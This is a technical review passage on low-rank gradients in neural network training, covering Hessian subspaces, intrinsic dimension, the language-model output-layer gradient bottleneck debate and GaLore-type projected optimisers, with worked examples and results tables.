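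The top component, which lies along the few steepest directions, does seem to help learning for the first few dozen steps. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, switched to top-only steps at different points in a run on 5,000 MNIST digits. When they switched at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50, and steps without the top component made slower progress during this period. After that, the results of Song and colleagues held. A low-dimensional gradient later in training therefore needs a different explanation from one at the start.

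Removing the top component for a whole run can also make training unstable and lower test accuracy. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a perceptron trained with ten directions removed at a learning rate of 0.01 reached a test accuracy of about 39%, compared with 39.7% for ordinary SGD. With twenty directions removed at a rate of 0.1, accuracy was between 20% and 33%, compared with 41% for ordinary SGD. Zakarin and Singh traced the instability to curvature. Under ordinary SGD the largest eigenvalues rise and then level off, but without the top component they keep growing until the steps are too large for the curvature. The oscillations across the valley apparently help keep the weights out of its steepest parts.

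They then gave the components inside and outside the top subspace separate learning rates. Larger steps outside the subspace lowered the training loss, but the best test accuracy came from settings that gave relatively more weight to the component inside it.

*BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same separation to speed up training. In a two-layer transformer, scaling the top component by factors from 0.1 to 3 hardly affected how fast the loss fell, though larger factors caused more loss spikes. Tripling the other component sped up training considerably, but tripling both made it diverge. With the top component halved and the other quadrupled, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 50 passes over the data to reach the test accuracy that well-tuned SGD with momentum reached in 200. A DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, had the same fourfold speedup. *DOME* (2025)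 also treats the steep directions as a nuisance to filter out.

The projection result also holds when several machines share the work. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, used four workers that each took five steps on their own batches before averaging their weights. Projecting the averaged step onto the top subspace stalled training, while removing the component in that subspace left training almost unchanged. Both results held for a perceptron, a convolutional network and a transformer.

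The differences between the workers' weights just before averaging also gave a cheap estimate of the top subspace, with no need to compute the Hessian. Along a direction with curvature λ and noise variance κ², the variance of these differences after τ steps is proportional to

κ² · [1 + (1 − ηλ)² + … + (1 − ηλ)^(2(τ−1))].

The bracket equals τ in a flat direction and is smaller in a moderately steep one, because the slope pulls the workers back together. With five steps and ηλ = 0.5, it is 1.33 instead of 5. So the workers can differ most in steep directions only if the noise there is large enough to outweigh this pull. Dimlioglu and colleagues cite evidence that the noise variance grows with λ or even λ², which would be enough in most cases.

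### Training in random directions

A useful subspace doesn't have to contain much of the gradient. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) fixed a random subspace before training and never left it. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the random start, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z holds the only d numbers that training can change. They increased d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training, and called that value the intrinsic dimension.

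Li and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simple problem that has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The weights in the first group must add up to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a flat, 990-dimensional set of solutions. A random subspace almost always meets this set if it has ten or more dimensions, and almost never does if it has fewer. Accordingly, they found solutions once the subspace dimension d reached 10.

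For MNIST, a perceptron with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions, and LeNet, a convolutional network with 44,426 weights, needed about 290. Across 20 perceptrons whose weight counts differed by a factor of 24, this number, the intrinsic dimension, varied by a factor of only 1.33, so extra weights mostly added solutions.

A random 750-dimensional subspace of a 199,210-dimensional space holds on average 0.4% of the squared length of any given vector, including the gradient. Training confined to such a subspace still reached 90% of normal accuracy, while steps confined to the top subspace, which held about 90% of the gradient's squared length, made no progress. The two experiments used different networks, and the second started partway through training, but the gap is large enough to show clearly that a subspace's share of the gradient is a poor guide to whether it is useful.

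The required dimension depends on the starting point and the target loss. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021), Larsen, Fort and colleagues repeated such runs on five image data sets and found that the chance of reaching a given loss jumps from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of dimensions. This threshold was higher for lower target losses. For demanding targets, taking a few ordinary training steps (4, 8 or 16) before fixing the subspace lowered the threshold.

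A round bowl shows both effects. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to a single solution in D dimensions. A random d-dimensional subspace through the start can remove a fraction d/D of the squared distance, so reaching a loss ε from a starting loss L₀ takes about

d = D(1 − ε/L₀).

With D = 1,000 and L₀ = 1, reaching a loss of 0.5 requires 500 dimensions and reaching 0.1 requires 900. If ordinary steps first bring the loss to 0.625, reaching 0.5 requires only 200. If a network's loss curved equally in all directions, as the bowl's does, training in a random subspace of 750 out of 199,210 dimensions would achieve almost nothing. Such training works because most directions are so flat that the set of good solutions extends very far.

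Larsen and colleagues make this precise with Gordon's escape theorem, a result about when random subspaces miss a set. They project the set of weights with low enough loss onto a unit sphere around the starting point and measure its Gaussian width w, roughly its average extent in random directions. A random d-dimensional subspace of the D-dimensional weight space is likely to miss the set if d + w² is less than D. The projected set is wider when the starting point is closer to the low-loss weights, so a random subspace needs fewer dimensions to reach them.

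The intrinsic dimension can exceed the smallest number of trainable parameters that would suffice. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the measured value depends on the tolerance and on the optimiser, which may fail to find a solution that the subspace contains. In its experiments, networks with most of their weights removed and the rest fine-tuned often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed. The measured value also depends on the 90% cut-off. When Li and colleagues required the full accuracy of a well-tuned network, the dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly D.

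### Directions that training leaves alone

In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) differentiated through an entire training run to find how a small change to the starting weights alters the final ones. The result is the training Jacobian, a matrix J with entries ∂θᵢ(final)/∂θⱼ(start). If the loss has constant curvature λ along some direction, gradient descent with a small learning rate η multiplies a displacement in that direction by about e^(−ηλt) over t steps. The corresponding singular value of J is near zero where the loss curves sharply upward, because training erases the displacement, and exactly 1 where the loss is flat, because training leaves the displacement unchanged.

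The network had 64 hidden units and 4,810 weights, and it learned to classify small images of digits. About 3,000 singular values of J were extremely close to 1, and displacements of the initial weights along the corresponding directions still pointed the same way after training. Along one such direction, this held even for a displacement of length 1,000. Roughly 500 singular values were well above 1, so training magnified small differences along those directions, and about 750 were clearly below 1. The boundaries between the groups are gradual.

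The 3,000 unchanged directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for test digits, but they affected those for images of random noise. The directions were similar for different random starts and even for shuffled labels, and they almost disappeared when Belrose and Scherlis trained the network on noise images. In the deep linear networks with whitened inputs, the target determined which directions were idle, but here the inputs mainly determined them. Part of the reason is the outer-product form of the gradient. For example, the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every image have a gradient of zero and keep their starting values.

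Belrose and Scherlis then trained the network inside subspaces taken from each group. About 300 directions with the smallest singular values were enough, or about 1,000 with the largest. With the directions whose singular values were closest to 1, training failed until the subspace included about 4,000, well over the 3,000 that training leaves unchanged. These subspaces come from a finished training run, so they show how many directions are enough but don't provide a way to train with less compute.

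| Directions allowed | Number | Total weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Hessian subspace, from mid-training (Song and colleagues) | 10, or 2 for two classes | Varies | Loss stops falling |
| All except the top Hessian subspace (Song and colleagues) | All but 10 or 2 | Varies | About as good as ordinary SGD |
| Random, perceptron on MNIST (Li and colleagues) | 750 | 199,210 | 90% of ordinary accuracy |
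| Random, LeNet on MNIST (Li and colleagues) | 290 | 44,426 | 90% of ordinary accuracy |
| Smallest singular values of J (Belrose and Scherlis) | About 300 | 4,810 | Training works |
| Largest singular values of J (Belrose and Scherlis) | About 1,000 | 4,810 | Training works |
| Singular values of J closest to 1 (Belrose and Scherlis) | About 4,000 | 4,810 | Training fails with fewer |

Song and colleagues use "bulk" to mean everything outside the top Hessian subspace, which is where the learning happens. Belrose and Scherlis give the word a nearly opposite meaning, the set of directions that training leaves unchanged, where almost no learning happens. The two claims are compatible. In the network with 4,810 weights and ten classes, the bulk as Song and colleagues define it would have 4,800 dimensions, enough to include all of the roughly 3,000 unchanged directions and about 1,800 others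 in which training does change the weights.

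## The output layer of a language model

The image classifiers had ten classes and much wider hidden layers, so the number of outputs limited the gradient. A language model has the reverse proportions, because it scores every token in its vocabulary and the vocabulary size V is usually many times the hidden width D. With V = 49,152 and D = 2,048, for example, there are 24 outputs for every hidden unit. The errors at the outputs can therefore have far more independent directions than the hidden layers can receive. Two studies from 2026 agree on this geometry but disagree about whether it slows training.

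### What reaches the hidden layers

At each position in a text, the model condenses the tokens so far into a hidden vector h of D numbers. The output layer, or LM head, multiplies h by a V-by-D matrix W to produce the logits z = Wh, which the softmax function turns into probabilities p. As in any classifier trained with cross-entropy, the residual g (the gradient with respect to the logits) is p minus the one-hot label for the token that comes next.

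Backpropagation multiplies this residual by the transposed output weights, so the gradient with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = Wᵀg.

We can split g into a component g_∥ in the space spanned by the D columns of W and a component g_⊥ perpendicular to that space. Since Wᵀg_⊥ = 0, only g_∥ affects the gradient at h. Every earlier layer receives its error signal through h, so g_⊥ does not affect those layers at this step.

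In a small example with four tokens and a two-dimensional hidden vector h, the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If h = 0, each token has probability ¼. When the first token is correct, g = (−¾, ¼, ¼, ¼), so a descent step on the logits themselves would raise the first and lower the other three equally. But Wᵀg = (−1, 0), so a descent step in h raises the first logit, lowers the third by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. The part of g that a change in h can produce is g_∥ = (−½, 0, ½, 0), which has two thirds of the squared length of g. The rest is g_⊥ = (−¼, ¼, −¼, ¼). A step along −g_⊥ would raise the first and third logits together, which no change in h can do because with this W one is always the negative of the other.

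Because the limit D is the full width of the hidden layers, the output layer doesn't force low-rank gradients on them.

### A residual of nearly full rank

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) compares the change a training step makes to the logits with the change specified by the residuals. The hidden vectors for all positions form the columns of a matrix H, and the residuals form the columns of a matrix R. The logits are WH, which has rank at most D both before and after the step, so the change has rank at most 2D. If R has rank greater than 2D, no step can match it.

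R usually does have a higher rank. If only one token ever follows a context in the training data, the context's residual is negative for that token and positive for every other token, and its entries add up to zero. The columns of R for k such contexts, each with a different next token, and the rows for those k tokens form a k-by-k matrix. When k is less than V, the omitted rows contain positive entries, so the negative entry in each column of this matrix is larger in magnitude than the sum of the others. The matrix is therefore invertible, and R has rank at least k. If every token has such a context, the rank is V − 1, the same limit as for any classifier trained with cross-entropy. Long contexts rarely repeat, so k should be close to V in a large corpus. Godey and Artzi measured nearly full rank in the Pythia language models.

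Here too, a matrix can have high rank even though a small share of its directions accounts for most of its size. For Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the residual matrix R, but reaching 99.9% took up to 30,000 when the batch held 500,000 tokens. Token frequencies probably explain much of this concentration. At the start of training, when the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, the squared singular values of R roughly equal the number of times each token occurs in the batch. If the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the 1,000 most common of 49,152 tokens make up 66% of the text.

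Pythia-1B has a hidden width of 2,048, so an output layer aligned with the strongest directions could pass on more than 70% of the residual matrix, but the trained output layers pass on far less.

### How much gets through

Godey and Artzi measured the missing part in five families of trained models (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3) and report that 95% to 99% of the norm of the logit gradient falls outside the directions that W can return. According to the notes to their released models, *Gradient Bottleneck* by nthngdy (Godey's username), the cosine between the full gradient and the surviving part is about 0.1 to 0.3, so the surviving part is about 10% to 30% as long as the full gradient. The two results are compatible because the missing and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the full gradient. For example, a missing part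 95% as long as the full gradient leaves a surviving part 31% as long.

A random D-dimensional subspace would contain a fraction D/V of the squared length, or 4% for D = 2,048 and V = 49,152, which gives a cosine of 0.2. According to the notes, the trained output layer behaves like a projection onto such a subspace. In OLMo-2-1B, the loss of signal grew slightly over the first few billion training tokens, then stayed almost constant until late in training, when it fell slightly.

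The surviving signal is also less specific. In the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the signal that reached the hidden layers of GPT-2 models for "1907" also favoured nearby years and unrelated fragments such as "metry". For "May", it also favoured other months, "Might" and "Must". Godey and Artzi regard this as noise. Some of it may be useful, since a model that raises the probabilities of related tokens together can generalise from one to another.

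They also changed the logits directly, by a fixed distance, and measured how far the loss fell. Moving along the full gradient lowered the loss by orders of magnitude more than moving in the direction that a step in h would produce. For small moves, a cosine of 0.1 to 0.3 explains only a factor of 3 to 10. The rest of the difference probably arises because W stretches some directions much more than others. But no model with this output layer could follow the full gradient, which treats every logit in every context as a separate adjustable number. Wᵀg already contains everything about how the loss responds to small changes in h, so measuring how much of the full gradient is lost can't show that training suffers.

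### Output layers of rank 32 to 4,096

To test the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models that differed only in the output layer. Each had the same six-layer transformer of width 4,096, with 1.8 billion parameters, and was trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text. Godey and Artzi limited the rank of each model's output matrix to D by writing it as a product of two matrices with inner dimension D, which they varied from 32 to 4,096 across the models.

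The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after 11 billion, a 16-fold difference in speed. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six question-answering and reasoning tests and weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Rank of output layer | D/V | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.07% | 41.4 |
| 64 | 0.13% | 43.9 |
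| 128 | 0.26% | 44.9 |
| 256 | 0.5% | 47.2 |
| 512 | 1.0% | 47.7 |
| 1,024 | 2.1% | 48.5 |
| 2,048 | 4.2% | 48.9 |
| 4,096 | 8.3% | 49.4 |

About four fifths of the improvement came between ranks 32 and 512. Even small language models usually have a hidden width above 500, so the 16-fold figure is not an estimate of what ordinary models lose. For them, the more relevant result is that accuracy still rose by 0.55 points from rank 2,048 to 4,096.

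A low-rank output layer also restricts the predictions a model can make, which is the older meaning of "softmax bottleneck". Godey and Artzi argue that this restriction matters less than it seems, because two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in each context any probability. They prove this by placing the tokens' output vectors around a circle, pointing h at the most likely token's vector and adjusting h's length. Basri and Jacobs study the same question for the several most likely tokens in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026). *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that, on a sample of contexts, logits of rank 2,560 could fit the observed next-token frequencies far better than trained models did, including a model with a hidden width of 2,560.

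These results make it unlikely that limited expressiveness is the main problem at a rank of several thousand. They don't rule it out at rank 32, where the loss depends on the probabilities of thousands of tokens, not just the most likely one. The eight models therefore can't show how much of the slowdown comes from the backward pass.

### Lowering only the backward rank

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects. In his main test, the model computed its ordinary logits and the output layer received its ordinary update. He changed only the gradient sent to h, replacing W in Wᵀg with its best rank-r approximation and rescaling the result to its usual size. He compared this with a low-rank output layer like Godey and Artzi's, tuning the learning rate separately for each version and averaging over five random starts.

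He used two small models trained on Wikipedia text. One predicts single bytes, with 256 outputs and a hidden width of 32. The other has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a width of 96 and about 2.3 million parameters.

| Model | Rank | Extra loss, backward pass only | Extra loss, low-rank output layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 16 of 32 | 0.063 | 0.144 | 44% |
| Bytes | 8 of 32 | 0.080 | 0.183 | 44% |
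| Bytes | 4 of 32 | 0.202 | 0.293 | 69% |
| Tokens | 48 of 96 | 0.059 | 0.180 | 33% |

In the larger model, the 95% confidence interval for the backward-only performance drop was 0.017 to 0.101. It included zero when Murugan left out the random start he had used to choose learning rates. The interval for the low-rank output layer was much higher, at 0.155 to 0.204.

Murugan correctly concludes that an experiment with a low-rank output layer can't isolate a backward bottleneck. But the harm from restricting only the backward pass is not negligible, and its share of the total harm was largest when the rank was cut the most, to an eighth of full rank. Godey and Artzi cut the rank to as little as 1/128 of the full width. The backward pass could therefore account for a good part of their 16-fold difference, although we can't tell how much from the small models.

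Neither kind of cut shows that an ordinary model would benefit from receiving more of the residual. The backward-only cut removes directions in which h can change the logits, so its gradient is no longer exact. In an ordinary model, g_⊥ corresponds to changes in the logits that h can't produce.

### The missing part trains the output layer

The part of the residual that can't reach h still has an effect, because the gradient of the output layer itself is

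∂L/∂W = ghᵀ = g_∥hᵀ + g_⊥hᵀ.

The second term changes the token vectors in W, which changes the directions that W can return at later steps. In the four-token example, it could stop the first and third logits from being exact opposites once h is no longer zero. Godey and Artzi's update rule for W also uses the full residual, so calling the missing part "destroyed" is accurate only for the layers below.

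Murugan removed this second term from the output layer's update in the byte model while leaving the gradient at h exact. The loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89, a larger increase than any of the rank cuts caused. This shows that ordinary training depends on the missing part, but not whether the hidden layers would also benefit from it.

Another test added outputs that were never the correct answer. With the same byte text and a hidden width of 32, the loss was 2.259 with 256 outputs, 2.253 with 1,024 and 2.264 with 4,096, so a larger V did no harm by itself. The residual for an output that never occurs is its predicted probability, which training quickly pushes towards zero, so the extra outputs add little to the residual after that. The test doesn't cover a real vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which would add thousands of directions that carry information.

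### A language of repeated tokens

Godey and Artzi give the example of an artificial language called SpamLang, in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. The model only has to predict the symbol it has just seen, and two hidden dimensions are enough to express the solution. Yet a transformer with a hidden width of 576 and 106 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, learned the language less well as the vocabulary grew. Godey and Artzi attribute this to the gradient bottleneck.

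Murugan points out that a larger vocabulary also leaves fewer examples of each symbol. Training used 640,000 sequences (5,000 batches of 128), which is about 4.9 sequences per symbol for the largest vocabulary in the original experiment, 131,072 symbols. Each sequence has 64 positions, so the model makes about 300 predictions per symbol, but the 64 predictions within a sequence all repeat the same example.

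He demonstrated the difference with a simpler model, consisting only of token vectors and a linear output layer. It had to learn a fixed random pairing of 1,024 symbols:

| Sequence length | Sequences per symbol | Predictions per symbol | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 0.03 | 100% |
| 64 | 2 | 128 | 6.12 | 26.6% |

With four sequences per symbol in both cases, sequences of length 1 and length 64 gave the same loss. Repetition added nothing.

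This is a serious objection, but the two tasks are not equivalent. A transformer has to memorise a random pairing symbol by symbol, but it might learn a general rule for copying and need few examples of each symbol. Murugan's test shows that the original experiment changed two things at once, but not which of them made the transformer fail. Repeating the original experiment with a fixed number of sequences per symbol would separate their effects.

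### A second path for the gradient

Godey and Artzi, who wrote the first study, come closest to replying in a later paper, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026). They add a second output layer that predicts the next token by copying the token at an earlier position in the text. This layer chooses among the t positions so far instead of V tokens. Since t is usually much smaller than V, more of the error passes back through the layer. At early positions, up to 85% of the error's norm gets through, compared with less than 1% through the ordinary output layer of the same small model.

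With the copying layer added, models learned SpamLang at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, where the ordinary model reached 34% accuracy. But every earlier position in SpamLang holds the right answer, so the layer is correct whichever position it copies from, and the model only has to learn to use it. The result therefore doesn't show that the ordinary model did worse because it lacked a better gradient path.

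In the more informative tests, on real text, copying models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters had lower loss than ordinary models of the same design. They also predicted tokens better than the ordinary models when they put almost no weight on copying, which suggests that the shared hidden layers had improved. In the smallest size, copying lowered the loss by 0.031, but by only 0.008 when Godey and Artzi blocked the gradient from the copying layer to the hidden layers. Copying brought no gain in a model that predicts bytes, where the ordinary output layer can return the whole residual because the hidden width (576) exceeds the number of outputs (257).

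Both results match the bottleneck theory's predictions, but each comes from a single random start and has another possible explanation. A copying layer needs hidden features that help it find the right position, and blocking the layer's gradient stops the model from learning them, whether or not the ordinary path is too narrow. Moving from tokens to bytes also changes what there is to copy. A name can be a few tokens but many bytes, and after the first few bytes the rest may be easy to predict without a copying layer.

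### The experiment that would decide

Evidence from both sides supports the view that most of the residual can't reach the hidden layers at a given step, that cutting the rank of an output layer slows learning, and that simple attempts to restore the missing signal have failed. Godey and Artzi tried pushing W towards orthogonality, penalising the mismatch between the logit change and the full gradient, and sending errors back through a fixed random matrix. All three slowed training. Murugan tried several extra routes into the hidden layers, including some that adapted during training, but none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-chosen learning rate.

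He also tested whether the surviving share of the gradient helps predict a model's final loss. Across 894 checkpoints, adding this share to basic predictors such as the current loss and learning rate reduced the prediction error by 8.2%. The uncertainty interval ranged from a 23% reduction to a 3.4% increase, so it is unclear whether the share improves the prediction.

Murugan's design is better at identifying the cause, but Godey and Artzi's is much closer to practice. Murugan's larger model has about a thousandth as many parameters as theirs and was trained on only 1.2 million tokens. Its loss of 5.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 390, so it was still at an early stage of learning. Its output layer was already narrow for its vocabulary, with 85 outputs per hidden unit, compared with 12 in the full-rank model of two billion parameters. The harm from the backward pass could therefore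 be larger or smaller at full scale.

The most direct test would combine the two designs by training the two-billion-parameter transformer with its full output layer and lowering only the backward rank, from 4,096 to 32. If the 16-fold slowdown remained, the backward pass would be its main cause. If most of it disappeared, the low-rank output layer would have slowed training mainly by limiting the model's predictions. The original eight models took about 760 GPU-hours in total, so this test is feasible.

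That experiment would explain the slowdown in models with deliberately narrow output layers, but it wouldn't show whether ordinary models lose anything. To test that, Murugan proposes keeping the model's predictions unchanged and adding a path for the missing gradient signal. Training with this path would have to outperform exact backpropagation across learning rates, random starts, tasks and model sizes, with the largest gains where the output layer passes back the least signal. The copying models don't meet this standard because the copying layer changes the predictions as well as the gradient.

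## Training language models with projected gradients

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so its state takes up twice as much memory as the weights. If gradients are close to low-rank, an optimiser could keep these averages for a few hundred directions of each matrix and ignore the rest. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to train language models with much less memory. In later experiments, the ignored directions mattered in pretraining, and many of the chosen ones depended on which examples were in the batch.

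### The algorithm and its memory use

For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m ≤ n, GaLore works as follows:

1. Every T steps, compute the singular vectors of the current minibatch gradient G, and store the top r left singular vectors as the columns of an m-by-r matrix P.
2. At every step, project the gradient to R = PᵀG, which has r rows instead of m.
3. Update Adam's two running averages with R, and compute Adam's step N, which has the same shape as R.
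4. Map the step back with W ← W − ηαPN, where α is a fixed scale factor.

If the matrix has more rows than columns, GaLore uses the right singular vectors instead. Zhao and colleagues set T to 200 and found that values from 50 to 1,000 made little difference.

The table counts the numbers stored for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at r = 512.

| Stored numbers (millions) | Adam | GaLore |
|---|---|---|
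| Weights | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Running averages | 33.6 | 4.2 |
| Projection matrix P | – | 2.1 |
| Total | 50.3 | 23.1 |

GaLore therefore cuts the optimiser's state by 81% and the total by 54%. An ordinary adapter of rank 512 would bring the total to 29.4 million, because the adapter needs storage too.

Ordinary Adam can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step, but GaLore runs Adam inside the small space, so each step has rank at most r. The accumulated change can have a higher rank because the projection P changes during training. At r = 512, eight completely different subspaces would together fill all 4,096 dimensions, and using all eight takes 1,600 steps. GaLore is therefore far less restrictive than the projection tests on image classifiers, which kept at most ten directions for the whole network.

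### Low rank from what is left to learn

The theory behind GaLore concerns a later stage of training than the low-rank first gradients in the earlier sections. Zhao and colleagues study descent directions (gradients with the sign reversed) of the form

D = A − BWC,

or averages of such terms over examples. For squared error, A comes from the labels, B from the later layers and C from the layer's inputs. Linear networks and deep ReLU networks both have gradients of this form. With small starting weights, BWC is negligible and D is close to A, which has low rank if the target does.

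The later cause needs no low-rank target. Suppose that from some step onwards A, B and C stay constant, and that B and C have no negative eigenvalues. A step of gradient descent adds ηD to W, so the next descent direction is

D_new = D − ηBDC.

As in the earlier valley example, each component of D shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ per step, where λ is its curvature, so the steep components vanish first. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the two smallest distinct curvatures, everything else shrinks relative to the flattest component by a factor of at most

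(1 − ηλ₂)/(1 − ηλ₁)

per step. The stable rank of the gradient therefore approaches that of its flattest component.

A single 100-by-100 layer shows the effect. Let B be the identity, and let the inputs have variance 1 in 99 directions and 0.1 in the last. If D starts as the identity and η = 0.1, the stable rank falls from 100 to 15.7 after 10 steps, 3.2 after 20 and 1.01 after 50. By then the gradient's squared size has dropped from 100 to 0.37, and almost all of it lies in the direction that the layer learns most slowly. At a small initialisation, by contrast, the gradient is strongest in the directions that a network learns first. If all curvatures are equal, as in the layer that learned to copy its input, the stable rank doesn't fall.

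In a real network, A, B and C change with every batch and with every update to the other layers. Zhao and colleagues expect them to stay roughly constant only for limited periods. Their proof covers plain gradient descent, not Adam.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the gradient's stable rank ends up at most n/2 in any layer whose activations don't span all n input dimensions. For a width of 4,096, that limit is 2,048, four times the rank in the example above. Their derivation has a gap, because it treats the component with zero curvature as the one that survives, and that component lies outside the span of the activations. The gradient is a sum of outer products with those activations, so it has no such component. They mention a missing component as a rare failure, but under these conditions it is always missing.

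### Pretraining results from 2024 and later

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used GaLore to train models of the LLaMA design on web text, and their perplexity looked close to that of models trained with Adam. At seven billion parameters, after 19.7 billion tokens, GaLore with 8-bit optimiser state reached a perplexity of 14.65 and 8-bit Adam reached 14.61, in one run each. This version of GaLore could also train the model on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

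Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Frozen Subspace*, repeated the comparison at three sizes and found larger gaps.

| Parameters | Rank and width | Adam, Zhao and colleagues | GaLore, Zhao and colleagues | Adam, Zhang and colleagues | GaLore, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 128 of 256 | 34.06 | 34.88 | 27.71 | 31.50 |
| 130 million | 256 of 768 | 25.08 | 25.36 | 23.27 | 24.88 |
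| 350 million | 256 of 1,024 | 18.80 | 18.95 | 18.21 | 19.68 |
| 1 billion | 512 of 2,048 | 15.56 | 15.64 | – | – |

At 130 million parameters, where both groups trained on 2.2 billion tokens, the gap between GaLore and Adam grew from 0.28 to 1.61. Most of the increase came from a better Adam result, so the original comparison probably understated GaLore's disadvantage.

The ranks in the table are between a quarter and a half of the model's width, and much smaller ranks do badly. For a model with 130 million parameters, *MISA* (2025) reports a perplexity of 24.63 with Adam, 28.27 with GaLore at rank 256 and 44.88 with GaLore at rank 32.

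Fine-tuning needs far fewer directions than pretraining. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model of width 768, on eight language tasks, GaLore with a rank of only 4 averaged 85.89, compared with 86.28 for full fine-tuning. A plausible reason, given in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026), is that fine-tuned weights stay close to their starting point, so the gradient's subspace changes little, whereas in pretraining the subspace is high-dimensional and shifts substantially.

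### When noise picks the directions

GaLore computes its projection directions from a minibatch gradient, which is the true gradient plus noise from the choice of examples. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't. *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the noise can then completely determine the projection.

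In a two-by-two version of the counterexample, the true gradient is 1 in the upper-left entry and 0 elsewhere. Each batch adds +10 or −10 to the lower-right entry, with equal probability. The top singular vector is e₂ for every batch, so at r = 1 the projection keeps the noise and discards the whole true gradient. The upper-left weight never moves. Ordinary SGD would still train it, because the noise affects a different weight and averages out.

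He and colleagues prove that problems exist on which GaLore's true gradient never falls below some fixed level. This holds for any rank below full, any refresh interval and any optimiser inside the subspace. It is a worst-case result, and they also prove that GaLore converges in three situations:

- The gradients contain no noise.
- The batch for choosing the subspace grows with the length of training.
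- The noise is equally strong in all directions.

Language-model training meets none of these conditions, so He and colleagues' method, GoLore, projects the gradient onto a random r-dimensional subspace instead of the one spanned by the singular vectors. In the small example, a random direction keeps half of the true gradient on average. They prove that GoLore converges with ordinary batches when the optimizer is SGD with momentum.

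Early in training, the singular vectors still capture the true gradient well, so random directions are wasteful. He et al. therefore recommend starting with GaLore and switching to GoLore for the last part of the run. When they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no questions, switching for the last 30% of steps raised accuracy from 79.79% to 81.96%.

In *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2025) still project the gradient G onto singular vectors, but sometimes train on the part of the gradient that this projection removes. In each period, a layer uses (G − PPᵀG)/q with probability q and PPᵀG/(1 − q) otherwise, so the expected value is G. On a 20-by-20 version of the counterexample, GaLore combined with Muon failed to converge, while this method ended about as well as ordinary Muon.

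### How reproducible the subspace is

Noise can also affect the choice of subspace far from a minimum. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, split a batch in two and computed the top 128 directions from each half, without any training in between. He measured the distance between the two subspaces through the angles θ₁ to θ_r between them, as

√(2r − 2 Σ cos θᵢ),

which is zero if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are perpendicular. In the language model Pythia-160M, averaged over four layers, the distance was 0.73 of the maximum. The subspaces before and after a full refresh interval were 0.74 apart, so nearly all of their apparent movement was already present between two halves of one batch. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of this model's 768 dimensions would be about 0.80 apart. Only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible.

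The singular values around the cut-off are almost equal, so a tiny disturbance can rotate the singular vectors there a long way. A few directions, up to about 20, hold half of the gradient's squared size, but near the 128th each singular value is only about 0.5% larger than the next. For example, if a matrix has 1 and 0.995 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing both zeros to 0.01 turns its singular vectors by 38 degrees. If the diagonal were 1 and 0.5, the same change would turn them by only about one degree.

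Averaging over more data helped less than expected. If the weak directions were pure noise, averaging N gradients would shrink their singular values in proportion to N^(−½), but Thomas measured roughly N^(−¼) up to N = 64. The weak directions therefore contain real gradient as well as noise. The gradient over the whole data set has a definite top-128 subspace unless two singular values are exactly equal, so Thomas goes too far in concluding that no amount of averaging would make the subspace well defined. But the evidence is strong that it is not well defined for batches of practical size. He found the same pattern in ten language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and within the Pythia family the number of reproducible directions fell from about 50 in the smallest model to about 21 in the largest.

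Zhang and colleagues describe a seemingly opposite problem. In a LLaMA model with 60 million parameters, the overlap between successive dominant subspaces rose sharply after the early stage of pretraining and then levelled off. They argue that this confines the updates to similar subspaces, making it hard for the accumulated change to reach a high rank. Their remedy, SARA, draws r singular vectors at random, with a higher probability for those with larger singular values. It closed 27% to 42% of the gap in perplexity between GaLore and Adam.

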